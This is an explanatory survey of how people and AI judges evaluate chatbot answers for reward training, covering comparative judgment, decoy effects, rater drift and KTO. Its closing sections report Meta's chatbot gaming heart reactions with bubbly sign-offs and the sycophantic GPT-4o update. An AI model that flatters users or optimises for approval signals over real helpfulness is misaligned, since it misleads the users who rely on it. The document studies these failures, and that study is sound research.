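In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) studied crowd workers who scored human and machine stories either separately or together. Gehrmann and colleagues cite the paper as a case where researchers needed experts, such as English teachers, to tell human text from machine text. Seeing a human story alongside a machine one could give a crowd worker some of the knowledge that a teacher already has.

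*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether comparison also helps experts. Professional translators judged news translations from Chinese to English and from English to German. In one format, they saw one translation at a time and marked each error with its type and severity. In another, they marked errors in two translations side by side. In a third, quicker format, they saw two translations and only chose the better one or "about the same". The same three people judged each translation in every format.

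The agreement figures in the table are corrected for chance. The last four rows show how consistently a translator marked the same error when it appeared in two translations.

| Measure | One at a time, marking errors | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, choosing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
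| Ties, Chinese–English | 7.4% | 16.6% | 18.6% |
| Ties, English–German | 6.9% | 11.5% | 16.2% |
| Same error marked alike, systems shown together, Chinese–English | 26.8% | 67.5% | – |
| Same error marked alike, systems shown together, English–German | 45.1% | 78.7% | – |
| Same error marked alike, systems not shown together, Chinese–English | 26.8% | 46.9% | – |
| Same error marked alike, systems not shown together, English–German | 45.6% | 63.5% | – |

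Consistency matters because two translations often contain the same mistake. If a translator marks it in only one, the other scores better by accident. Seeing both translations together makes this less likely, which probably explains why ties became more common. In Bansal and colleagues' study, by contrast, comparison reduced ties from 41% to 31% of pairs. Their scale had only seven points, so two unequal answers could easily get the same score, whereas adding up individual errors rarely gives two translations the same total.

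Translators also became more consistent across translations they did not see side by side. Song and colleagues suggest that making comparisons may have refined the translators' internal standards for detecting errors, which they could then apply to other translations. But the translators did the one-at-a-time task in 2023 and the side-by-side tasks in 2024, and worked on other projects in between, so they might have become more consistent through practice alone.

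Translators could have become more consistent without finding more real errors, so Song and colleagues reviewed 50 passages from one Chinese–English system. They found many accuracy errors that translators had marked in the side-by-side task but missed when they saw one translation at a time. The evaluability hypothesis would predict this, because a second translation can draw attention to a wrong meaning in the first. Part of the increase, however, came from translators reclassifying some style or terminology errors as accuracy errors. For English–German, the proportions of error types hardly changed.

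Comparison had little effect on which system ranked higher. All three formats gave the same order for every Chinese–English pair. For English–German, one of the five pairs changed order when translators chose the better translation without marking errors, but the two systems did not differ significantly. Song and colleagues estimate that this choosing task costs about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time. They also report that comparison did not significantly increase agreement among these experts, and suggest that it might help crowd workers more.

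The side-by-side task also let the researchers check for a contrast effect. Translators marked errors in one system's German output twice, each time next to the output of a different system, and its two scores were almost the same (−0.29 and −0.31, where lower is better). Song and colleagues take this as a sign that comparison does not distort a system's absolute score. But the other two systems were about equally good, at −0.35 and −0.32, so even a strong contrast effect would have produced similar scores. A better test would pair the same system with an excellent system and a poor one.

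Best–worst scaling uses comparison to replace rating scales altogether. Annotators usually see four items and pick the best and the worst. If they pick A as the best and D as the worst, they have also shown that A beats B and C, and that B and C beat D. Two picks therefore settle five of the six possible pairs. *You are an expert annotator* (2024) gives the formula for an item's final score:

score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) / times shown

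If an item appears in eight sets and annotators pick it as the best three times and the worst once, it scores 0.25. Annotators don't have to decide what counts as a 3, or stick to that decision as they see more examples.

In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) compared the two methods by having people judge how positive or negative 3,207 English words and phrases were. With the same total number of annotations, best–worst scaling gave significantly more reliable results.

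The advantage may be smaller for chatbot answers because comparing four long answers takes much more reading and memory than comparing four words. How people choose between two items can also depend on the other items in the set. A best–worst score depends on the other answers in the sets too, so if all the answers are bad, the least bad one can still score 1.

### When style sways the comparison

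Comparison can also draw attention to irrelevant differences. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four AI judges from the Llama and Qwen families. Each judge first chose between two chatbot answers in a series of pairs. Another model then rewrote the losing answer in a more assertive, elaborate or ingratiating style, with instructions to keep all its facts and mistakes.

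The rewrite flipped the judges' preference in about 35% of cases when they compared the two answers directly, but in only about 9% when they scored each answer separately. The results were similar for all three styles, and larger judges were no more resistant than smaller ones.

In another test, Tripathi and colleagues used pairs of answers that both followed every formatting instruction in a prompt, but one also had a distracting style. A program could check the formatting, and the judges were told to consider nothing else. When the judges scored the answers separately, they gave both the same score in 85–93% of cases, depending on the judge, but when they compared the answers side by side, they declared a tie in only 2–7%. Style was the main remaining difference between the answers, so the judges seem to have used it to choose when comparing them.

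Scores can also be stable because the judge is insensitive to differences in quality, as when it gives every answer a 5. Tripathi and colleagues checked for this by making the worse answer break one, two or all three formatting instructions. When the worse answer sounded assertive, separate scores still identified the better one, but the accuracy of direct comparisons fell sharply, especially when the worse answer broke only one or two instructions. The separate scores were therefore informative on this task, although broken formatting rules are easier to spot in a single answer than missing plumbing advice.

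*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that whether it is better to judge answers alone or side by side depends on the answers. The study measured how often AI judges agreed with human preferences on two sets of answer pairs. One set contained ordinary chatbot answers. In the other, the worse answer looked impressive but did not do what the user had asked. The table shows the results for four OpenAI models.

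| AI judge | Ordinary answers, scored separately | Ordinary answers, compared | Deceptive answers, scored separately | Deceptive answers, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

For four of the five judges, comparing answers worked better than scoring them separately on ordinary answers and worse on deceptive ones. The fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, did better with separate scores on both sets. Ties may exaggerate the advantage of comparison on ordinary answers, because two equal scores counted as a tie even if people had preferred one answer. On the deceptive set, where every pair had a winner, GPT-3.5 did worse than random guessing when it compared the answers.

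Jeong and colleagues then asked a judge to explain the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing. In 64 of the 100 wrong verdicts they examined, the explanation correctly described what was wrong with the answer the judge then chose. Seeing the answers side by side therefore seems to change how much weight the judge gives to faults, more than whether it notices them, although a model's written explanation does not always reflect how it reached its verdict.

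Their remedy was to have the judge assess each answer separately, then compare the answers using both assessments. On the deceptive answers, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 36.1% to 54.2% and GPT-4o mini's from 68.0% to 78.1%, but GPT-4o gained only 0.3 points. When GPT-3.5 saw both answers while writing the assessments, its accuracy rose only to 37.6%, so the benefit seems to come from assessing each answer before seeing the other.

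### Would people make the same mistakes?

Neither study shows that comparison makes people more susceptible to style. The judges were also models from 2024 or earlier. Jeong and colleagues found that the harm from comparison on deceptive answers fell from 16 points for GPT-3.5 to 2 for GPT-4o, so today's much stronger models may differ from both.

Psychological research gives reasons to expect that comparing two answers could make people either more or less influenced by a confident tone. Jeong and colleagues cite research in which people simplified complex decisions by focusing on limited information, which could lead raters to choose the more confident of two answers without checking either. The evaluability hypothesis suggests instead that tone should have more influence when people see only one answer, because a confident tone is easy to judge in a single answer and accuracy is not.

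People who judge one answer at a time are certainly not immune to persuasive mistakes, as the experiments by Wen and colleagues showed.

The effect of comparison may depend mostly on what it reveals. If only one tap answer mentions the valve, seeing both helps the rater notice a serious fault in the other. If both omit it, the rater learns nothing about the valve and may give more weight to style, choosing the answer that sounds more confident.

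Researchers could test this with four versions of an answer: complete or incomplete, and plain or confident. They would randomly assign people to score the versions separately or compare them in pairs. Some pairs would differ only in completeness, some only in tone, and some in both, with a plain, complete answer against a confident, incomplete one. Researchers would also include a neutral rewrite to measure how often people change their minds because of wording alone. Some participants would judge the same material twice in the same format, to measure ordinary inconsistency.

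Researchers could compare the two formats on the same scale by calculating the AUC from the separate scores, counting each tie as half. If people formed the same impressions in both formats, the AUC should match the share who pick the complete answer when they have to choose. Some raters may score more harshly than others, which could lower the AUC, so each person would need to score several answers for researchers to correct for this.

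Another group could read one answer each and try to fix a real tap. Their results would show which differences between the answers matter to someone who sees only one.

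## How a third option changes a choice between two

People often choose among more than two AI answers. A customer service agent may pick one of several replies a model suggests, and OpenAI's contractors ranked up to nine answers at a time. Adding an answer can change which of the others people prefer, even if hardly anyone picks the new one. The formula developers commonly use to learn from such choices assumes this doesn't happen.

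### What the formula assumes

The assumption is the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), in the form that the psychologist Duncan Luce gave it in 1959. Write P(A | S) for the probability that someone picks A from a set of options S. IIA requires that, for any two sets S and T that both contain A and B,

P(A | S) / P(B | S) = P(A | T) / P(B | T)

If A gets twice as many votes as B when they are the only options, A must still get twice as many as B when C is added.

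The logit model extends the Bradley–Terry formula to any number of options. Each option has a reward r, and

P(A | S) = exp(r_A) / (sum of exp(r) over all options in S)

The formula for B's probability has the same sum in its denominator. Dividing A's probability by B's cancels the sum and leaves exp(r_A − r_B), which depends only on A and B. The logit model therefore always satisfies IIA.

Regularity, a weaker rule than IIA, requires only that a new option not make an existing one more popular. As *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* explains, any choice pattern that breaks regularity also breaks IIA, but some patterns break IIA without breaking regularity.

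### Three ways people break it

In the similarity effect, a new option takes votes mainly from the option it resembles. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that guesses someone's favorite pet. Half the population loves dogs and half loves cats, so "dog" and "cat" each get half the votes. If "feline" is added as a third option, dog lovers still choose "dog", while cat lovers split evenly between "cat" and "feline", so the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A logit model that gives all three words equal rewards predicts 1/3 each, which would require a third of dog lovers to switch to a word for cats.

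In the attraction effect, adding a decoy makes people more likely to choose the option that is better than the decoy in every way. *Deviations of rational choice* describes an experiment by Simonson and Tversky, who offered one group a choice between $6 and a nice pen. They offered another group the same choice plus a plain pen. Almost nobody chose the plain pen, but more people chose the nice one when the plain pen was available.

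In the compromise effect, people choose an option more often after a more extreme option is added, because the original option is now in the middle. For example, people might choose a medium-length answer over a short one more often when a very long answer is also on the list.

The pen figures below are experimental results, and the others are illustrative. The last column shows how the original two options would share the remaining votes under IIA.

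| Effect | Two options | Three options | Shares under IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Dog 50%, cat 50% | Dog 50%, cat 25%, feline 25% | Dog 37.5%, cat 37.5% |
| Attraction | Money 64%, nice pen 36% | Money 52%, nice pen 46%, plain pen 2% | Money 63%, nice pen 35% |
| Compromise | Short 50%, medium 50% | Short 25%, medium 55%, long 20% | Short 40%, medium 40% |

Tversky demonstrated the similarity effect in the 1970s. The effect seems almost unavoidable when two options are near-copies, because people who don't care which copy they get will split their choices between them.

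The attraction effect is more disputed. *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* lists findings of the effect in gambles, consumer products, visual judgments and even slime mould, but notes doubts that it is robust in consumer choices. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) found it mostly when numbers described the products, and rarely when people could see or taste them. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, cite a reply from the effect's discoverers, who say it replicates consistently if researchers keep the main features of the original design.

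*Attraction to similar options* found that decoys worked better when they were positioned to give the target an advantage on its weaker attribute. Experience may reduce the effect. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* found the effect in British wine purchases, but much less of it among people who bought wine often.

The compromise effect seems weaker than the attraction effect, at least in the gambling experiment that *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour* reports. Participants chose dominated decoys in only 2% of trials but extreme options in 27%, so the extreme options were plausible choices as well as context for judging the others.

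A decoy can change someone's choice by improving their judgment. Someone who knows little about pens may learn from the plain one that the other is unusually nice, much as Hsee's students learned from a second music dictionary how many entries to expect. But if they already knew what the pen was worth, the decoy has changed their choice without improving their judgment.

### Decoys and AI text

No experiment appears to have shown a decoy effect in people's ratings of AI-written text. The available tests have language models, rather than people, make the choices. The effect may also be harder to produce with prose, because readers have to work out that one answer is worse than another in every way, whereas a table of prices and scores makes this obvious.

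Valkanova and Yordanov asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between job candidates. In one task, one nurse had three years of experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, and another had six and three. A third candidate, the decoy, had two and five, making this candidate worse than the first nurse on both counts but worse than the second on only one. Across six occupations, adding a decoy of this kind made both models more likely to choose the candidate it resembled, except when GPT-4 was hiring a mechanical engineer. Warning the models about decoys did not remove the effect.

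Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, report that training models to follow instructions strengthens such biases, but their decoy results are mixed. When they added a worse version of the cheaper of two products, the model Flan-T5 chose the cheaper product 20 percentage points more often. When they added a worse version of the expensive product instead, the model chose the expensive one 18 points less often, whereas an attraction effect would have made it choose that product more often. The third option seems to have pushed the model towards the cheaper product both times.

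Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, found a similarity effect in Jev, a commercial model that sorts text by giving each category a probability. They took cases where Jev divided its probability between the correct category and a wrong one, and added a paraphrase of the wrong one. The correct category's average probability fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%, although IIA predicts a fall to about 49%. This is similar to the dog lovers' votes, which don't depend on how many words for "cat" are available.

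### When most of the answers are alike

Xu and colleagues showed that near-copies of an answer can cause a reward model to learn the wrong preference. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether the physicist Robert Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. Both usually answered, correctly, that he did not, but GPT-3.5's answers tended to be more concise and GPT-4's more informative.

Xu and colleagues also used GPT-4 in place of the human annotators and told it to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. It picked answers written by GPT-4 in about 70% of cases, regardless of how many were on the list.

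A reward model trained on 800 choices between a GPT-3.5 answer and a GPT-4 answer predicted the simulated annotators' choices on new pairs about 70% of the time. It almost always scored GPT-4's answer higher. Another model, trained on 800 choices among one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, tended to score GPT-3.5's answer higher, and its accuracy was below 50%, worse than random guessing.

The three GPT-4 answers split 70% of the choices, about 23% each, while the GPT-3.5 answer got 30%. To match those shares, the logit model assigns the GPT-3.5 answer a reward that is higher than each GPT-4 answer's by ln(30 / 23.3), or about 0.25. It then predicts that the GPT-3.5 answer will win 56% of direct comparisons with a GPT-4 answer, but it actually wins about 30%.

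More generally, suppose a share p of raters prefers one style, and each list contains k answers in that style and one in the other. The logit model ranks the less popular style higher when p / k < 1 − p, or equivalently when p < k / (k + 1). With three similar answers, this threshold is 75%, so a style preferred by 74% of raters ranks lower.

The problem can get worse as a model improves. Xu and colleagues also analyzed lists made up entirely of answers from the model before training. If the model already writes mostly in the popular style, several answers in a list tend to share that style and split its votes. By their formula, if 80% of the model's answers are in the popular style and each list has four answers, training favors the other style unless more than 66% of raters prefer the popular one. The formula assumes that raters have no preference among answers in their preferred style.

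### Why pairs mostly avoid the problem

When a pair contains one answer in each style, no third answer can split the vote, so the more popular style gets more votes and the reward model learns to score it higher. In Xu and colleagues' formula, the majority a style needs in lists of two is always 50%, whatever mix of answers the model writes.

Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could convert choices from longer lists into pairs, but warn that this may have other flaws. Suppose 100 raters each pick one answer from a list of one concise and three informative answers, and the developer records each pick as beating the other three. If 30 raters pick the concise answer, it gets 90 wins over informative ones. The other 70 raters' picks add only 70 wins over the concise answer, because their remaining comparisons are between informative answers. The concise style therefore wins 56% of the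 comparisons between styles, the same wrong figure as before.

Full rankings avoid this, because the 70 raters would place all three informative answers above the concise one. The informative style would then win 210 comparisons and lose 90. OpenAI collected full rankings for InstructGPT, so its longer lists did not create this problem.

Some training methods, such as inclusive learning, fail even with pairs. Inclusive learning aims to make a model's answers reflect the variety of people's preferences, and it treats the probability that the model writes a text as a measure of how much people like that text. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an idea with 10 possible phrasings and 40% prefer an idea with 100. To match the votes, the model has to make each phrasing of the popular idea 1.5 times as likely as each phrasing of the other. Adding up the phrasings of each idea gives a ratio of 15 to 100,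 so the model expresses the popular idea only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favor long answers, which have more near-equivalent phrasings.

Near-copies can also distort ordinary pairwise training when raters have different tastes. When every pair gets the same number of votes, the standard method ranks answers by their average win rate. Suppose a thorough answer wins 60% of its comparisons with a friendly answer and 60% with a brief one, and the friendly answer beats the brief one 85% of the time. The friendly answer ranks first, with an average of 62.5% against 60% for the thorough one. If the developer adds a near-copy of the friendly answer that wins half its comparisons with the original, the friendly answer's average falls to 58.3%, and the thorough answer, still at 60%, ranks first.

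In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) tested the effect of adding near-copies to a set of AI-written descriptions of Paris, using simulated annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The copies changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art. When the researchers gave each description less weight the more it resembled others, adding the copies hardly changed the scores. Similar models on a leaderboard could cause related problems.

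It is unclear how often this happens with real raters. Procaccia and colleagues say their example does not show how common near-copies are. Xu and colleagues present results for one question but mention similar results for others. They leave the design of a better algorithm to future work. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) points out that a voting method unaffected by near-copies would also prevent the failure they found.

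### Judging against the best that was possible

Raters may also compare what they see with options that aren't on the screen. For example, a rater might see two clips of a robot that loses one point for each step until it reaches a charging station. In one clip it takes two steps towards the station, and in the other it takes two steps away. Researchers usually assume that people compare the total reward in each clip. Under that assumption, people should have no preference, because both totals are −2.

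Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge by regret instead, meaning how far the behavior falls short of the best that was possible. In a task without chance events,

regret = best possible total from the start − (reward in the clip + best possible total from the end)

If the robot starts five steps from the station, the best possible total is −5. After two steps toward the station, it has lost 2 points and will lose at least 3 more, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. After two steps away from the station, it has lost 2 points and will lose at least 7 more, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Knox and colleagues put the difference in regret into the Bradley–Terry formula, which predicts that people will prefer the clip of the robot moving toward the station 98% of the time.

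To test this, Knox and colleagues taught people to steer a delivery van around a grid, then asked them to compare short clips of routes. On 1,812 preferences from 50 people, the average −log P penalty was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing. The improvement is modest, but the researchers had deliberately made the best route hard to find. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests whether people can learn to judge more as a preference model assumes.

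Regret is similar to the advantage that MacGlashan and colleagues described, but it compares an action with the best available action instead of the learner's typical one. A trainer who judges by regret would not become harsher about the same action just because the learner had improved.

The best possible answer often makes no difference to a choice between two answers to the same question. If the conversation ends after the answer, both regrets are measured from the same best total, which cancels out when they are compared. A plumber who imagines a perfect reply about a dripping tap might score both answers low, but would still pick the better one.

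In a longer conversation, an answer also affects what comes next. Asking the user what kind of tap they have doesn't fix anything immediately, but it makes a good next answer more likely. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) note in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that chatbot training usually maximizes the score of each answer separately and ignores later turns. This is less of a problem than it seems if raters judge by regret, because their judgments already account for those turns.

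### Options the rater never considered

A learning algorithm can also be wrong about which options a person compared. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging stands out, and never notices a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

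The same could happen if a rater picks one of three tap answers after reading only two. Suppose the algorithm starts with two equally likely explanations: the rater cares about completeness, or the rater cares about tone. Each implies different rewards.

| Answer | Did the rater read it? | Reward if completeness matters | Reward if tone matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly, but omits the valve | Yes | 1 | 1 |
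| Curt, and says to turn the handle harder | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Curt, but complete | No | 2 | 0 |

The rater picks the friendly answer. If the algorithm uses the fact that the rater read only two answers, the logit model gives this choice a probability of 73% under either explanation, so the choice isn't evidence for either one. If the algorithm wrongly assumes that the rater read all three, the choice has a probability of 24% if completeness matters and 58% if tone matters. The algorithm then gives the tone explanation a probability of 70%. After three choices like this, that probability reaches 93%, even if the rater cares only about completeness.

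Freedman and colleagues simulated mistakes of this kind with a robot that learned from routes a human demonstrated across grids containing lava. The mistakes often left the robot's behavior unchanged, but a few made it much worse. In the worst cases, the robot wrongly counted a better route among the human's options and left out the worse routes that the human had rejected. The human's choice then looked like the worst one available, and the robot inferred that the human wanted to go through lava.

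They suggest that designers should lean towards assuming too many options rather than too few, which makes such reversals less likely. The tap example shows that assuming too many can still mislead an algorithm.

Showing raters a pair reduces the risk, because the algorithm at least has a record of which two answers were on the screen. A user who gives a single answer a thumbs down may be comparing it with a fuller answer that another assistant gave last week, and the algorithm has no record of that answer.

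## What training learns from absolute and comparative labels

A user who becomes stricter gives a thumbs down to some answers they would once have accepted, and the developer can't tell this change from a fall in quality. The change doesn't show up when the user chooses between two answers, because the extra strictness counts against both.

### Why a moved standard cancels in a choice

Suppose a rater's standard moves, so that the scores of both answers change by the same amount a. The gap between them, which is all that the Bradley–Terry formula uses, stays the same:

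(s_A + a) − (s_B + a) = s_A − s_B

A rater who becomes stricter and lowers the scores of two tap answers from 5 and 4 to 3 and 2 is still just as likely to pick the better one. The penalty −log P also stays the same, so training produces the same reward model. The shift a can differ between raters, days and questions, as long as it is the same for both answers in a pair. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes reward modeling as logistic regression on differences between answers to the same prompt.

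A shift in rewards makes no difference in the reinforcement learning step either. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, draw on a known result about the model that best balances reward against the penalty for drifting from its starting point. It gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Adding a to every reward for a question multiplies all these values by exp(a / β). That factor disappears because the probabilities have to add up to 1.

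### Changes that do not cancel

A change in the raters' weights changes the gap between the two answers' scores. In the earlier example, the clumsy but complete tap answer was 0.9 points ahead when accuracy counted for 70% of the verdict, and 1.2 points behind when it counted for 40%. The Bradley–Terry formula converts these gaps into win rates of 71% and 23%. If a developer collects half the comparisons before the raters change and half after, the complete answer wins 47% overall. The reward model scores the two answers nearly equally, although the raters clearly preferred the complete answer before the change and the other answer after it.

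Raters can also become sharper or less sharp at telling answers apart. A multiplier k expresses this:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(s_A − s_B)))

With a gap of 1, the better answer wins 62% of the time when k is 0.5, 73% when k is 1, and 88% when k is 2. If k doubles for every rater, the reward model learns the same order but with gaps twice as large. Doubling every reward has the same effect on training as halving β, so the trained model moves further from its starting point. The simulated Atari trainer that Ramesh and colleagues used also multiplied rewards instead of shifting them.

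Disagreement between raters can shrink the gap a reward model learns between two answers' scores. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that Bradley–Terry reward models learned smaller gaps when trained on the actual split of votes than when trained on only the majority's choice. A small gap can therefore mean either that two answers are about equally good or that raters have strong but opposite preferences.

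Some researchers estimate sharpness separately instead of assuming it is constant. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) gives each group of raters with similar values its own sharpness. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) lets sharpness depend on the models being compared, and estimates a k of 1.37 for two versions of the same model in Chatbot Arena's 2024 log. At that k, a gap that would normally give the better model 60% of decisive votes gives it about 64%.

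Dropping comparisons can also reintroduce the effect of a shifted standard into the data. Bansal and colleagues removed pairs that raters had called equal, because their pairwise training method could not learn from them. Rho and Lee (2025) point out in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* that pairs labeled as having no valid response were discarded from HelpSteer2-Preference, a public dataset.

When raters become stricter, they reject both answers more often, mostly on hard questions. Suppose half the answer pairs are for easy questions, where raters' impressions of the two answers average 2 and 1, and half are for hard questions, where they average 0 and −1. All impressions vary with a standard deviation of 1.

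| Threshold | Easy pairs kept | Hard pairs kept | Hard questions among the pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.6% | 58% | 37% |
| 1 | 92% | 18% | 16% |

The reward model would get less practice on the questions where the language model most needs to improve.

Developers can keep the rejected pairs by counting each one as half a win for each answer, as *RSI Arena* (2026) does when it rates models from votes, but this distorts the results in a different way. In the earlier example of two answers averaging 0 and 1, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 slightly increased the better answer's share of decisive votes. If rejected pairs count as half wins, the same change lowers its win rate from 75% to 73%.

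### Absolute labels keep the standard

When a rater accepts or rejects a single answer, there is no second score to cancel the threshold r:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(s − r)))

The table starts with a rater who puts A at 2 and B at 1, with a threshold of 1 and a k of 1.

| What changes | Accepts A | Accepts B | Chooses A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% | 50% | 73% |
| Threshold rises by 1 | 50% | 27% | 73% |
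| Sharpness doubles | 88% | 50% | 88% |
| New weights lower A by 1 and raise B by 1 | 50% | 73% | 27% |

A higher threshold does little harm if it applies to every label in a dataset, because A still does better than B. It causes more trouble when a developer pools labels from different periods. Suppose raters judge an older model's answers, with an average impression of 0, at a threshold of 0. A year later, stricter raters judge a newer model's answers, with an average of 1, at a threshold of 1. Both models have an acceptance rate of 50%. Yet in direct comparisons, the newer model would win

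Φ((1 − 0) / √2) = 76%

of the time. The pooled labels give the reward model no reason to score the newer model's answers higher on average. It can still learn from differences within each period, such as stricter raters accepting answers that mention the valve more often than answers that don't. But it will underrate whatever improved from one model to the next.

The developer could detect the problem by showing the stricter raters some of the older answers. They would accept only 16%, which means the threshold rose by z(50%) − z(16%) = 1. Chen and colleagues recommend recording the date of every absolute verdict so that developers can make this correction. They also cite research showing drift in the other direction, in an online labor market where average feedback scores rose sharply without a matching rise in quality.

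### Scores and cut-offs

A reward model can learn to predict scores directly. Bansal and colleagues converted scores from 1 to 7 to numbers between 0 and 1, then trained one to minimize the squared difference between its prediction and the rater's score. If half the raters give an answer a 5 and the other half, after becoming stricter, give it a 4, the best prediction is 4.5.

Developers can turn absolute scores into comparisons by subtracting one from another, but this cancels out the rater's standard only if the rater applied the same standard to both answers. If the rater has become stricter since last year, a better answer this year might get the same 5 as last year's answer, making the difference 0.

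A fixed cut-off has a similar problem. Suppose a developer trains a model only on answers that score at least 4. As raters become stricter, fewer answers pass, and those that do are better than the ones that passed before. With the thresholds from the pooled example, the older model's pass rate would fall from 50% to 16%. Keeping the best fifth of each batch would hold the amount of data steady, but a bad batch would still contribute a fifth of its answers.

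Applying the cut-off to a Bradley–Terry reward model's scores avoids drift as long as the reward model stays the same. But those scores have no natural zero, so a cut-off chosen for one reward model isn't meaningful on the scores of its replacement.

### KTO and its reference point

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. KTO, introduced by Ethayarajh and colleagues, needs only single answers labeled "desirable" or "undesirable". The name refers to Kahneman and Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people perceive outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

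KTO measures how much more likely an answer has become during training:

r = log(probability under the current model / probability under the starting model)

It then gives the answer a value, which training tries to increase:

value if desirable = σ(β(r − z₀))

value if undesirable = σ(β(z₀ − r))

Here r is this log ratio, not the rater's threshold as before, σ(x) is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), and z₀ is the reference point. If an answer has become twice as likely, r is 0.69. With z₀ = 0.2 and β = 1, the answer's value is 0.62 if it is desirable and 0.38 if it is undesirable.

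The reference point is the current model's overall divergence from the starting model. Measuring it exactly would take too long, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by matching each question in a batch with the answer to a different question and averaging the log ratios, using 0 if the average is negative. Removing the reference point lowered one model's scores by 3.6 points on a reasoning benchmark and 4.0 points on a mathematics benchmark.

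KTO's reference point therefore helps training, but it does not measure the rater's standard. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that a person's reference point would give too much weight to outputs the person had recently judged, and KTO has no term for this effect.

The effect of drift follows from the formulas. If a share p of an answer's labels are "desirable", its average value is

(1 − p) + (2p − 1) × σ(β(r − z₀))

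Training makes an answer more likely if p, the share of its labels that are "desirable", is above 50%, and less likely if p is below 50%. An answer with an average impression of 0.5 gets 69% "desirable" labels at a threshold of 0 but only 31% at a threshold of 1, so raising the threshold from 0 to 1 would make training discourage an answer that it used to encourage.

KTO's label weights can offset some of this. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving desirable labels between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones. If the totals are equal, training makes an answer more likely when its acceptance rate is above the dataset average, rather than above 50%. Equal totals would undo much of the effect if all raters became stricter about everything, but they wouldn't help with the pooled example, where both batches already have an acceptance rate of 50%.

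KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. But most of the experiments used labels derived from comparisons, with the winner of each pair marked desirable and the loser undesirable. A shift in the rater's threshold for calling an answer good can't affect such labels, but the better of two bad answers is still marked desirable. Developers still use KTO, and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on it to train models that write code. An advantage of feedback from running a program is that a test doesn't become stricter as programs improve.

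### Thumbs and hearts

Companies also train on reactions from their users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model to predict whether its chatbot's users would give an answer a heart. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, so the team raised the share to 10% in a training set of a million examples. The team counted every answer without a heart as a negative example, including those that users hadn't reacted to.

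Changing the proportions in this way makes the predicted chance of a heart far too high, but it should roughly preserve the order of the answers. Rho and Lee warn against this rebalancing when a reward model's zero point must be meaningful, because rebalancing adds a constant to the learned rewards.

Han and colleagues used the reward model to score ten versions of the chatbot on 10,000 fixed prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts in live tests, in which the company randomly assigns users to different versions at the same time. Drift affects all versions, so comparing them removes most of it, much as a choice between two answers does. The correlation therefore doesn't show that users would keep giving an unchanged model hearts at the same rate.

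Meta then trained models on a combination of predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety. A small weight on hearts raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7% in a live test, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and the chatbot's tone became more bubbly. With too much emphasis on hearts, the model also learned to end messages with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

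OpenAI had a more public failure with GPT-4o in April 2025, when an update made the model noticeably more sycophantic and the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Live tests had looked good, partly because they also measured thumbs up and down. Some expert testers, however, had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. An earlier note, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

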